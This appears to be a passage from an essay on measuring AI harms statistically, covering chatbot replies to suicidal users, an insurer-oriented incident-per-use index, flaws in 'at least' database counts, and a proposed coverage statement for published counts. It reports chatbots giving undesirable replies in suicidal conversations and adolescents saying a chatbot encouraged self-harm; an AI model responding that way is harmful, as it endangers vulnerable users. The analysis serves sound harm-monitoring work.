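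These differences affect the direction of the trend less than one might expect. Suppose other chatbots handled 25% of the conversations in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and gave undesirable replies 60% of the time in both years. The overall share of undesirable replies would still have fallen from 60% to about 43%. The trend would disappear only if suicidal conversations were much more common on the other platforms than on ChatGPT. That is possible for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers.

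A survey of users would avoid relying on company data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites one in which 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If the sample was representative, that means millions of teenagers. This is hard to reconcile with 4 million conversations among users of all ages, unless many of those surveyed understood "encouraged" more broadly. Repeating the same questions each year could show a trend, which a single survey can't.

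There is also little reason to extend the 2025 trend into 2026. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Every conversation included a suggestion to seek outside help, but when the simulated user refused, some chatbots dropped the subject almost at once while others kept returning to it through nearly ten refusals. In all five products tested in two versions, the newer version persisted less. Whether persistence helps a suicidal person is a separate question, but anyone framing a monitoring question has to specify which behaviour they count as harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts, found that some protections got worse after OpenAI launched its teenage mode in August 2026.

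### An index built for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to measure reliability across generative AI as a whole, much as road safety researchers measure deaths per mile. Its incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023:

- generative-AI incidents in the AIID;
- OpenAI's disclosures of user notices, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material;
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and similar reports;
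- lawsuits involving generative AI.

The usage index combines active users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and, with double weight, companies' spending on access to models. By 2025 incidents had grown 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

The fall doesn't depend on any single source. Dropping one series at a time left the 2025 ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations with one or two series removed. But this test can't detect a bias that the sources share. According to the report, growing under-reporting to the AIID probably far outweighs the effect of greater public attention. This would make AI look safer per use even if it weren't. Under-reporting could explain the whole fall only if the chance of a failure appearing in the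 index had dropped by about 80% in two years.

The companies' series include harms that the companies prevented, and they rise when companies invest in detection, so they probably make the fall look smaller than it was. The report acknowledges that mixing harms, prevented misuse and legal claims makes the index a very noisy measure, and that three annual figures can't establish a statistical trend.

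The choice of denominator matters even more. AIID incidents per unit of use fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025 when use is measured by company spending, which grew 25-fold. The report's only comparison within one company divides OpenAI's moderation actions by ChatGPT messages, and that ratio fell by just 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Spending and processed text are also poor measures of the opportunity for incidents. A model that generates long reasoning before replying uses far more text to answer the same question.

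### When a count is not a lower bound

Database counts are often reported with the phrase "at least". Mengesha and colleagues call such a count a "hard lower bound" in their methods, but in their appendix they call it only a "reasonable" one for most forms of harm. The appendix wording is right, because a count is a hard lower bound only if every entry describes a different, real harm of the kind being counted.

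AIM's 77 self-harm entries for 2025 fail that test, because they include duplicates and composites and give evidence of only four victims.

Whether such errors make the count too high depends on how much the database misses:

**count = harms × inclusion probability × entries per recorded harm + false entries**

Suppose 50 people die in driverless-car crashes, one in each crash, and the database records 90% of the crashes. If duplicates bring the average to 1.2 entries per recorded crash, the database will have 54 entries for 50 deaths. For a harm with a 5% chance of being recorded, each recorded case would need more than 20 entries on average before duplicates alone pushed the count above the true number. Saying "at least" before a count is therefore least reliable for the harms that databases cover best. It also fails for rare harms that attract many false reports, because the false reports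 can outnumber the real cases.

Ranges need the same care. The AIID's entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025 described between 23 and 970,166 victims, and only the lower figure could serve as a minimum.

Lower bounds for two years can't establish a trend, even if both are correct. If at least 2 people were harmed in 2024 and at least 12 in 2025, the true numbers could be 5,000 and 3,000.

### A coverage statement for published counts

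In 2026 the AIID's blog stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recounts, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The *Guardian* had called an informal post a study, and readers couldn't learn from the headline what the database covered.

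Editors can publish a one-page statement beside every count and include it in every download. The invented example below is for a database of welfare payments that software wrongly stopped. The line on changes in collection matters most, because the count rose by 60% but a new partner supplied 40 of the 90 additional entries.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| **Count** | 240 incidents in 2027 and 150 in 2026, by date of event, each as known on 1 March of the following year |
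| **Unit** | One person whose payment stopped; statistics, tests and trend stories are in a separate table |
| **Evidence** | For 2027: 90 confirmed, 100 probable, 50 possible |
| **Sources** | For 2027: 144 from news, 60 from two legal aid offices, 36 from a complaint line |
| **Languages** | Editors searched in English and Spanish; the complaint line also takes calls in one regional language |
| **Unobserved periods** | Northern province, 3–24 March 2027, during an internet shutdown |
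| **Changes in collection** | The second legal aid office joined in June 2027 and supplied 40 entries; without them the 2027 count is 200 |
| **Known gaps** | People who never learned that software was involved; speakers of two other regional languages; deaf claimants |
| **Exposure** | Unknown, because the agency doesn't publish the number of automated decisions |
| **The data can support** | "Software wrongly stopped the payments of at least 90 people in 2027"; "Reports from sources used in both years rose from 150 to 200" |
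| **The data can't support** | "Wrongful stops rose by 60%"; "The north is safer than the south"; "The software makes fewer mistakes than human staff" |
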